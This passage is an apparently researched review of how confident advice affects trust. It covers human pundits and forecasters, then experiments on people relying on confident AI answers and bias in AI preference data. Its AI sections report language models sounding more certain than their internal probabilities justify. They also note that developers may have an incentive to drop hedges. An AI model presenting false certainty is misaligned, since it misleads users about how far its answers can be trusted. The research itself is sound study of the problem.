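How much a mistake damages an advisor's reputation seems to depend on why people trusted the advisor. Vullioud and colleagues (2017) treat confidence as a commitment. By sounding sure, speakers invite others to rely on them and put their reputation at risk if the claim is false. According to Pozzi and Mazzarella's account of their findings, people believed confident speakers more readily, but when those speakers proved wrong, their reputations suffered more than those of mistaken speakers whom people had trusted for some other reason, such as past accuracy.

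If the same holds for professional advice, an unknown consultant who wins a client by sounding certain has more to lose from a mistake than an eminent one whom the client trusted anyway. The eminent consultant could then exaggerate more safely. Listeners would be partly justified in forgiving an eminent advisor more readily, because one mistake is weaker evidence against someone with a long record of success. They would be less justified if the advisor's eminence came from titles or fame.

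Confidence can also win people status, not just credibility. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, tested the theory that people are overconfident because it raises their status. Van Zant cites their work as evidence that people penalise overconfidence too little, and that confident people often get ahead and seldom suffer for it. This need not contradict the witness experiments. A juror has to decide whether to believe one statement, while colleagues deciding whom to respect or promote may weigh confidence alongside many other qualities. After a confident mistake, they could doubt someone's next estimate and still leave that person in charge.

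Advisors can also convey confidence through a firm voice, quick speech and an upright posture, without making any claim that could later prove false. Tenney and colleagues compared verbal with nonverbal confidence in *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019). Pozzi and Mazzarella cite the paper for the point that nonverbal signals are usually vaguer than words and so commit the speaker to less. If listeners mainly punish broken commitments, an advisor who says "the shares should do well" in a commanding voice may lose less credibility if the price falls than one who said "I'm 95% sure they will rise". The first advisor can deny having been certain, and the client has no stated number to compare with the result.

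In most of the experiments that found a penalty, advisors couldn't make such denials, because participants read exactly how sure each advisor had been, in words or as a percentage, and the experimenters told them whether the claim was true. Sah and colleagues doubt that people can judge political candidates or management consultants this way, because these advisors' predictions are often vague, depend on many conditions and take a long time to come true. For example, a consultant might promise that a reorganisation will "strengthen the company over time", without naming a measure or a date. If profits fall the following year, the client can't show that the promise was wrong, and the consultant can say it is too early to tell.

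## The forecasting records of famous pundits and analysts

### Tetlock's test of expert predictions

Pundits who make vague predictions are hard to prove wrong, like a consultant who promises to "strengthen the company over time". The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking experts for numbers. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he had the idea at 30, while he was the most junior member of a committee discussing Soviet intentions and American policy. He noticed that renowned experts were making authoritative predictions that flatly contradicted one another. He then spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts with more than 12 years' experience on average, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the experts as anonymous volunteers, including economists, political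 scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

Most questions offered three possible futures. *Experts make bad predictions* (Keenan, 2006) quotes a review by Louis Menand that lists them as the status quo, more of something (such as political freedom) and less of it. *Expert Political judgment* (Collins) gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings added up to 10. An expert who answered 2, 7 and 1 was giving probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%.

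This format explains why accounts of the study give different sizes for it. Begley counts 82,361 predictions in *Why pundits get things wrong*, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts. The larger number is for probability estimates, and a question with three outcomes produces three of them. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500 questions, or roughly 100 per expert.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is close to what the advice literature calls resolution. He compared them with a "chimp" that knows nothing and gives each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. Exactly one of the three happens each time, so the outcomes happen as often as the chimp predicts, and it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no resolution, because it rates every outcome as equally likely. An expert can beat it only by telling likely outcomes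 from unlikely ones without becoming badly overconfident.

The experts as a group did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they did no better than professionals from other fields answering the same questions. They expected change too often, and specialists did so more than outsiders. Rules that projected recent trends beat them, and more elaborate statistical models beat them easily. The best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best models explained 47% on average, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

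Experts with sweeping visions of the future were the most overconfident. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock describes "boomsters", who gave an average probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters", who gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. A boomster who said 65% every time would have an average Brier score of 0.38 on those scenarios, compared with 0.16 for the chimp.

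### Thinking style and fame

Tetlock found that thinking style distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and political leaning, left or right, made no significant difference. Borrowing from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he used "hedgehogs" for experts who explained events through one big theory and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and readily conceded points to the other side.

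| Forecaster | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Rules based on how often each outcome had happened recently | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Rules that projected recent trends forward | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

These figures come from Overcoming Bias's summary of the book. Hedgehogs scored worse than random guessing, and they did worse in their own fields than outside them. LeCompte suggests that their thinking became less flexible as they learned more.

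The book's evidence on fame is weaker than its evidence on thinking style. Overcoming Bias reports a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy. This was the strongest result for any background characteristic, but none of those results was statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that prominent experts were more overconfident. LeCompte reports a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence, and Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who received little public attention.

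Prominent experts could be more overconfident than less prominent ones without being right less often, like Anna compared with Ben. We should still expect some negative link between fame and Tetlock's accuracy scores, because those scores depend partly on calibration.

In a passage of the book quoted by Stafforini in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). A correlation of 0.28 is modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 59% of the less balanced half would also be in the more prominent half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. If thinking style were the only thing connecting fame with overconfidence, their correlation would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10.

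In his column, Tetlock measures prominence by Google hits and says that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits. However, a search count reflects many kinds of attention, including scholarly citations and criticism. Google also didn't exist until 1998, well after the study began, so the count can't measure how famous experts were when they made the early forecasts.

Popular accounts often present the mild link between fame and accuracy as the study's main result. Time's *Nick Kristof says I get things right* quotes the columnist Nicholas Kristof as writing that "the only consistent predictor was fame". Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, also calls fame the only predictor of accuracy, and Begley calls it the best one. These writers may have mistaken the list of background characteristics for the whole analysis. Thinking style was a stronger predictor, significant at the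 1% level. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock writes that what experts think matters far less than how they think.

In his column, he comes closer to the popular version, concluding that sceptics who suspect that fame goes with lower accuracy are "closer to the truth". But his argument is indirect, because it relies on hedgehogs being less accurate and also getting more attention. When both links are modest, fame may be a very weak predictor of any particular pundit's accuracy.

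### Was the test fair to bold experts?

Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* points out that Tetlock avoided questions experts would have found too easy to be worth answering, which removed many of the points on which a field agrees. His study therefore shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but it doesn't show that they are overconfident about their field's core findings. This objection is a weak defense of pundits, who are mostly invited to discuss controversial questions. But the study doesn't justify concluding that a doctor's diagnosis is barely better than chance.

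Tetlock also tested whether a few spectacular successes could make up for hedgehogs' many failures. Hedgehogs gave probabilities of 0% or 100% more often than foxes did, so he tried giving extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus closed the gap. Adjusting for question difficulty didn't close it either. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but the credit had to be implausibly large before they caught up.

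Political forecasters aren't always this overconfident. Those Moore and colleagues studied in the later geopolitical tournament were only slightly overconfident, but they were different people answering different questions, so the comparison doesn't show why they were better calibrated.

Tetlock's experts gave their forecasts anonymously, so the prominent ones were not performing for viewers when they claimed too much certainty, although they might have kept a habit learned in front of cameras. This fits Van Zant's finding that people who made the same judgments in private also showed most of his advisors' overconfidence. Because the experts were anonymous, readers can't check whether they included any of the best-known television pundits.

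### Bold predictions about baseball

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) measured the demand for confident predictions by counting Twitter followers. They chose sport because a game settles a prediction on a known date, while someone who recommends a share can always say that the price needs more time. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected more than a billion tweets containing the names of teams or their cities and used automated text patterns to pick out 1.6 million predictions.

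Smith and Wooten coded confidence by the strength of the wording. They counted a prediction that one team would "destroy" another as confident, but not a prediction that it would "beat" the other. Among people who claimed sports expertise in their Twitter profiles, they classified those with verified accounts as professional pundits and the rest as amateurs. They then estimated how the number of followers varied with confidence and accuracy, controlling for the account's age, tweeting frequency and engagement with other users.

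| | Followers gained by being right about every game | Followers gained by always being confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.5% | almost 17% |
| Amateurs | 7% | almost 20% |

In practice the contrast is even larger than the table shows, because pundits can always sound more confident by writing "destroy" instead of "beat", but can't predict every game correctly.

Smith and Wooten don't give the overall accuracy of professionals or amateurs, but they list six verified accounts as a sample. These include the broadcaster ESPN, which was right 41% of the time, and the presenter Mike Greenberg, who was right 15% of the time. Together the six were right about 41 times out of 131, or 31%, which is worse than choosing between two teams by coin toss. But six accounts are too few to represent all professionals, and Greenberg made only 13 predictions.

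The small numbers also weaken the finding that accuracy hardly matters to followers. Someone who guesses ten games at random will get 50% right on average, but scores of 30% or 70% are common. If each person's playoff score was mostly luck, it would have little connection with followers even if followers cared a lot about skill. Writing style probably varies less from week to week, so the study may have measured confidence more reliably than accuracy.

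Many of the accounts were about three years old and had probably gained most of their followers before making these predictions. Confident writing may have attracted those followers, or people with large audiences may have learned to write more boldly. Also, a fan who writes that a team will "destroy" its rival may be predicting a big win or just having fun, rather than claiming to be certain of the result.

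### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

A pundit can also become famous for a single success, such as being the only one to predict a crash. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting an extreme event, meaning one far from the usual outcome, can be a sign of poor judgment. The forecaster may or may not sound certain about such a prediction.

As an invented example, suppose a market crashes in one year out of ten, and 100 forecasters say each year whether it will crash. Half of them are careful and predict a crash in 20% of crash years and 2% of other years. The rest are reckless and predict a crash half the time, whatever the evidence.

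| Over ten years with one crash | 50 careful forecasters | 50 reckless forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the crash | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 9 | 225 |
| Share of all forecasts that were right | 90% | 50% |

Of the 35 forecasters who predicted the crash, 25 are reckless, so a correct prediction of the crash lowers the probability that a forecaster is careful from 50% to 29%. A correct forecast of an ordinary year raises it from 50% to 66%, because 49 careful forecasters but only 25 reckless ones make one.

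The result depends on how often skilled forecasters can predict rare events. If the careful forecasters had predicted 60% of crashes instead of 20%, 30 of them would have been right, compared with 25 reckless ones, and a correct prediction would be mildly good evidence of skill. The paradox misleads people who hear about a forecaster only after a success. It also disappears for anyone who looks at the whole record, because the 225 false alarms show which forecasters are reckless.

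Denrell and Fang report that their result is consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The survey matters because economists risk their reputations when they forecast, which might have deterred reckless forecasts. Denrell and Fang also note that managers and entrepreneurs who bet successfully on a big hit are promoted, get rich and may appear on the covers of business magazines. The people who promote and feature them are then rewarding a kind of success that can indicate poor judgment.

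### Skill and followers among stock pickers

A more recent test looks at investment advice, which can be checked continually against share prices. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social media platform where investors share ideas about particular stocks. The paper uses "finfluencers", short for financial influencers, to mean everyone who posts investment ideas, however many followers they have.

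Some stock pickers will do well by luck, so Kakhbod and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates luck from lasting skill. They measured skill by abnormal returns, the gains or losses that the investments' risk doesn't explain. They estimated that 28% of finfluencers were skilled, and that following them earned average abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month. Another 17% were unskilled, meaning their advice neither helped nor hurt. The other 55% were "antiskilled", and following them lost 2.3% a month, which would compound to a loss of about 24% over a year.

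Skilled finfluencers had fewer followers than unskilled or antiskilled ones. They also posted less, went against recent news and price movements, and were usually neutral, with only occasional strong opinions. The antiskilled chased stocks that had already risen, and both they and the unskilled were persistently too optimistic. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that people who post more attract more followers, whatever the quality of their advice. They argue that users could identify skilled finfluencers from their posting habits, but mostly don't.

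This resembles Tetlock's contrast between foxes and hedgehogs, but optimism about a stock is not the same as confidence in a forecast. Someone can be optimistic but unsure ("this might do well") or pessimistic but sure ("this will certainly fall"). The study therefore shows that followers favour people who give poor advice, but not that they favour them for sounding sure.

The size of the problem may also depend on the platform. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that selects its contributors, in which 56% of authors correctly predicted stock returns. They also cite an earlier study by Cookson and Niessner that found signs of skill among both professionals and novices, and no evidence of an antiskilled group.

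The three large field records disagree about whether audiences reward accuracy at all.

| Record | Measure of popularity | Link with accuracy | Link with boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | Media prominence | Slightly negative, not significant | More prominent experts more overconfident |
| Smith and Wooten's sports pundits | Twitter followers | Slightly positive | Stronger wording, more followers |
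| Kakhbod and colleagues' stock pickers | StockTwits followers | Negative | Less skilled, more popular groups more optimistic |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Predicting one month of baseball correctly takes a lot of luck, while the StockTwits model was designed to remove luck. The audiences also want different things. The StockTwits result is the most surprising of the three because an investor can lose money by following an entertaining pundit who is often wrong, while a baseball fan loses nothing.

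### Which comes first, fame or boldness

Producers and editors may prefer bold guests. Tetlock asks readers to imagine a media executive choosing between an expert who thinks things will most likely stay the same and one who grips viewers with talk of radical Islamists seizing control of an oil state. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he says that hedgehogs give better sound bites and make more unequivocal predictions, while foxes use many qualifiers such as "however" and "although".

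Smith and Wooten argue that the demand for confident pundits comes from the audience. No network or newspaper chooses the amateurs on Twitter, yet confident amateurs also had more followers. This is good evidence that editors are not the only reason confident pundits are popular. But editors could still strengthen audiences' existing preference, and viewers who grew up with confident television pundits may have learned to expect confidence from amateurs.

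In the passage that Stafforini quotes, Tetlock says that the causal link between overconfidence and media attention surely runs in both directions: overconfident experts may attract more attention because they are more quotable, but they may also be more likely to seek it.

Success could also make experts more confident. When a forecast came true, Tetlock's hedgehogs strengthened their views by 80% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, but when one failed they weakened them by only 19%. Foxes made 60% of the required change after a success and 59% after a failure. If a success and a failure should each move an expert's confidence by 10 percentage points, then after one of each a hedgehog would be about 6 points more confident than before, while a fox's confidence would be almost unchanged. A hedgehog with a mediocre record could therefore become more and more confident over time.

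Research on stock market forecasters first seemed to support this explanation, then complicated it. *The dynamics of overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2005) reported that successful forecasters became more overconfident and that experienced ones had "learned to be overconfident". The 2010 version reported that forecasters widened their ranges after a failure as much as they narrowed them after a success, which it described as partly rational learning. It still found that experience made overconfidence worse, but attributed this mainly to forecasters' knowledge getting worse.

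A forecaster who adjusts equally after successes and failures can still be badly overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, narrowing them by one step after each success and widening them by one step after each failure. The ranges keep shrinking as long as successes outnumber failures and settle only when the two are equally common, so the 90% ranges end up containing the outcome about half the time. To stay calibrated, the forecaster would have to widen the ranges nine times as much after a failure as they narrow them after a success.

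Finally, forecasters may become famous for rare successes, as in the example of the reckless forecasters. This could happen even if nobody prefers confident forecasters. Editors could look for experts who have been right and still choose poor forecasters, because the news covers correct predictions of a crash but not false alarms.

These explanations imply different sequences of events. If producers pick bold experts, the experts should already be overconfident before their first appearance. If fame makes experts bold, their overconfidence should grow afterwards. If rare successes create fame, pundits should become prominent suddenly, after one striking prediction, and their later forecasts should be disappointing. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow the same people from obscurity to fame, scoring their forecasts throughout. A correlation between fame and overconfidence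 across 284 experts can't show which came first, and neither can a count of followers during one baseball season.

### Would published scores help?

Tetlock doesn't think audiences deserve all the blame, because they have no trusted way to see which pundits are accurate. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Both groups favoured the loser, so a viewer who remembers only who was right would rate them the same. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.49 for the 70% forecast and 0.96 for the 98% forecast.

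He proposes that independent groups publicly score forecasts, so that people can see when they are giving up accuracy for entertainment or party loyalty. He hopes this would make pundits humbler. Kakhbod and colleagues used their model to simulate similar changes on social media. In the simulations, greater transparency evened out follower growth between good and bad finfluencers, and having the platform track quality directed more of that growth to the good ones.

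These predictions come from a model, and scores alone may not be enough. Scores help only if people consult them, and participants in the weight-guessing experiments checked confident advisors less often than unsure ones. Theories of forecasting contests also predict that a public ranking can tempt forecasters to exaggerate in order to win. Websites such as Pundit Tracker were already recording pundits' predictions when Smith and Wooten collected their tweets, yet confident pundits still had more followers.

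## Experiments on people taking advice from confident AI systems

Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar subject is much like a client with an unknown advisor. Researchers have adapted the standard advice experiment to test whether people follow confident AI systems as readily as confident people, and whether they lose as much trust in an AI system as in a person after a confident mistake.

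### A trivia game with an AI assistant

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked people questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and offered them answers from an AI agent called Marvin. Participants could rely on Marvin's answer or say they would look it up later. The researchers chose the hardest capitals on a trivia website so that participants would have to judge the answers mainly by their wording, which came from phrases that GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models often produced in 2023.

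In the first version, 25 people each judged 106 openings of answers, such as "I'm certain it's...", without seeing the rest of the answer or getting any feedback. They relied on openings that expressed confidence (strengtheners) 89% of the time and on openings that expressed uncertainty (weakeners) 10% of the time. They relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", 86% of the time, so they treated unhedged answers as confident.

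This matters because language models usually answer in plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models exam questions without asking how sure they were, only about 5% of the answers contained any words expressing certainty or doubt. Readers would therefore take nearly all the answers as confident, even though the wording didn't claim certainty.

Reliance on phrases between the two extremes was less predictable. Participants relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time, on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time. With 25 participants, the last two figures represent 13 and 20 people, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

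Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar task with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person judged some answers in that language and some in English. They relied on answers with strengtheners about 65% of the time, well below the earlier 89%, and on plain statements even more often. The rate seems to depend on the phrases and the participants, but people again read plain statements as confident. Participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are common in everyday Japanese and so signal less doubt.

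### What happens after confident mistakes

Relying on confident answers is a mistake only if they are wrong too often, so Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 new people for each of three versions of the game that let them learn from experience. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw Marvin's full answer, made their choice and got feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so participants would finish with zero points if they always relied on Marvin or never did.

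In the calibrated version, every right answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a weakener. Participants learned the pattern within about 20 rounds. Their reliance on answers with strengtheners rose from 94% to 99%, and their reliance on answers with weakeners fell from 7% to about 1%. Overall, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

The other two versions broke the pattern five times in the first 20 rounds and then followed it for the last 30. In the overconfident version, five wrong answers came with strengtheners, and participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% in the last 30. In the underconfident version, five right answers came with weakeners, and participants chose correctly 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 98% in the last 30. Therefore, only the confident mistakes had a lasting harmful effect on participants' choices.

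A score of 86% means about four wrong choices in 30 rounds. Because every confident answer in those rounds was right, participants could make mistakes only by rejecting a confident answer or accepting a hedged one. Across the overconfident version, they relied on about 9% of hedged answers, which would account for one or two of the four mistakes. They probably made most of the others by rejecting confident answers.

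The witness experiments found a similar asymmetry between confident mistakes and needless doubt, but they measured credibility as soon as participants learned the outcome. In the trivia game, distrust also outlasted the behaviour that caused it, since 30 rounds of perfectly calibrated answers didn't fully restore participants' trust. Buyers in Radzevick and Moore's advice market were quicker to forgive advisors who sounded surer the next time. One possible reason is that those buyers had to choose among advisors, whereas Marvin's users could always look up the answer without losing a point.

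Zhou and colleagues say participants relied too much on Marvin during the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version. They relied on 81% of answers with strengtheners, although only 66% of those answers were right. But this was reasonable under the points scheme, because relying on an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right gains a third of a point on average, while looking it up gains nothing. A participant who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong would have done best to rely on all of them. Relying on every confident answer and rejecting every hedged one would have led to the right choice 75% of the time, almost exactly what participants achieved. Their avoidable losses came later, when they doubted Marvin too much. More caution would have made sense if a wrong answer had lost them more than two points, as the stakes might warrant in medicine or law.

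The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. This raises the average scores and may also have removed some of the people most misled by the confident mistakes, in which case the actual harm would be larger. Participants' pay didn't depend on their points, and the harm described as "lasting" continued for 30 more questions in a single session.

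### What a model computes and what its users believe

The researchers scripted Marvin's confidence. Real language models compute probabilities for their answers, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information the text conveys. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

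Participants generally overestimated how often the models were right, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for telling them apart perfectly. The three models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while participants scored between 59% and 60%. If there are no ties, these scores correspond to gamma correlations of about 0.5 and 0.2. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

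The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated their accuracy no matter how the answers were worded. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

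In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) similarly found that language models judging the truth of political statements gave explanations that sounded highly assertive even when the models' internal certainty was low.

Asking a model to say how sure it is only partly solves the problem. When Rathi and colleagues told GPT-4o to include an expression of confidence, 11% of its most certain-sounding answers in English were wrong, as were 18% of those in Mandarin. These confident answers were only slightly more accurate than the rest, so someone who had learned from the calibrated Marvin to reject every hedged answer would have rejected many correct ones. Moore (2026) reported in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident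 on the easiest ones, so their stated confidence is most inflated on the questions users are likely to need help with.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of varying length that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The shortest versions stated only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words, while the longest were typically 64 to 115 words. The 179 participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer and when its explanation was longer. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

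The length of an answer therefore works as a second confidence cue. This cue may be reasonable between people, since someone who knows nothing about a subject will usually struggle to discuss it at length. But a language model can write a hundred fluent words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal probabilities by keeping only the judgments in which the two agreed. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, and they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matches a model's confidence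 can help users recognize doubtful answers, but they also need a better source of answers.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

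| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the system and more likely to be right. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. Hedging reduced but did not eliminate the harm from the system's wrong answers, and people with no AI were still slightly more accurate than any other group.

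Participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person, but not when it hedged impersonally. Their explanations fit this pattern, with 21% of the first-person group attributing the hedges to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. Similarly, Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated human advisors lower only when the advisors expressed doubt about their own judgment.

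The evidence that first-person hedges improve accuracy more than impersonal ones is weaker, because the two hedged groups did not differ reliably. When hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement. It reduced agreement from 85% for unhedged answers to 71% for hedged ones, while the first-person hedge reduced it from 80% to 73%.

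Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Hedging still helped because the system was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to doubt it was useful. First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. If the same effects held elsewhere, random first-person hedges would improve overall accuracy only when the system was wrong on more than about 26% of questions. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They suggest that users of a more accurate system would benefit only if its hedges appeared mainly on its doubtful answers.

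The hedges that most improved participants' accuracy also made them less willing to use the system. A developer who measures success by how many users return could therefore have a reason to remove the hedges.

### Later experiments on what people do with AI advice

The wording and answers in these experiments came from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so relying on them is more reasonable, but users also have fewer chances to discover that a confident answer can be wrong.

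Access to AI advice can make people more confident even when the advice is bad. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, but those with access to AI advice almost never did, although the advice was usually wrong. In one comparison, average confidence was 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it. When there was no reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to answer some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Rewarding accuracy made people override the AI more often. The experiments compared having advice with having none, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the AI sounding sure.

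*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Li and colleagues, participants became surer of their own judgments when an AI system expressed high confidence, and remained surer after they stopped using it. Feedback reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

This could weaken one of the few checks available to users who get no feedback. As Pescetelli and Yeung described, these users can compare an advisor's answers with the answers of their own that they are most confident in. People do seem to use their own confidence when deciding whether to follow an AI system. In a puzzle-solving experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own first answer and 36% when they were most sure. The check works only if users' confidence reflects what they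 know. If some of that confidence comes from earlier conversations with a confident AI system, they will be worse at judging when to overrule the next answer.

Giving users more information doesn't necessarily help them either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice. With a richer presentation, people followed right advice 77% of the time instead of 68%, but overrode wrong advice 35% of the time instead of 44%. Like the participants who read longer explanations, they became more willing to follow the AI without getting better at telling when it was right.

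In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on their confidence or on how much they said they relied on the system.

### How AI advice differs from human advice

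A human advisor who makes a confident claim risks their reputation, but a language model has no career or fees to lose. Its developer can lose customers, but the model's wording becomes more careful only if the developer notices the overconfidence and changes the model. Users who read a plain statement as a sign of confidence may be relying on a habit from human conversation, where people can usually expect to be held to what they state flatly.

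Users also rarely check the AI's answers. In the medical experiment, people without the AI said they had based their answer on their own internet search 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. Those with AI answers opened a linked source for only about a third of the questions, although they said they had used the links about twice as often. One participant said a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI. People with unhedged AI answers also took longer even though they searched less, averaging 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6 for people without the AI.

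Sah and colleagues' participants were less likely to buy feedback on confident advisors, and confident wording seems to discourage checking here too. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people did their own search 34% of the time when an answer had a hedge and 23% when it had none. In the earlier example of the bluffing advisor who is right 70% of the time, if listeners checked only 19% of claims, the expected penalty would be less than a third of what the advisor gained by sounding sure.

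## Confidence in the preference data and reward models used to train AI

Like the users in these experiments, the evaluators whose choices train AI systems often judge answers without checking them. Researchers have looked for a bias towards confident wording in published records of these choices, the mistakes evaluators notice, and reward models' scores.

### Doubt and certainty in four public datasets

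Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets of paired texts in which evaluators had chosen one text from each pair and rejected the other. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, and another was Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless conversations. The researchers measured how often the chosen texts and the rejected texts contained strengtheners or weakeners.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
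|---|---|---|
| Contained a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contained a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. The percentages imply that evaluators chose a text with a weakener about 47% of the time and a text with a strengthener about 48% of the time, where 50% would mean the wording made no difference. Evaluators therefore showed no preference for explicit certainty.

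Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators were biased against doubt, but their direct comparisons only partly support this. Evaluators chose texts with weakeners, such as "maybe", 8% less often than texts with strengtheners, such as "I'm sure". However, they favoured plain texts over both kinds by the same margin of 9%.

A preference for plain texts could still make AI systems seem overconfident, because people in the trivia game with Marvin took plain statements as confident.

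### Would an unbiased evaluator choose differently?

Evaluators who cared only about accuracy might also reject hedged answers more often, because hedged answers tend to be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave language models exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. Suppose an evaluator compares one answer of each kind, always picks a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise chooses at random. If the two answers' accuracy is independent, this evaluator will pick the answer with a strengthener about 60% of the time, even though the wording has no influence on the choice.

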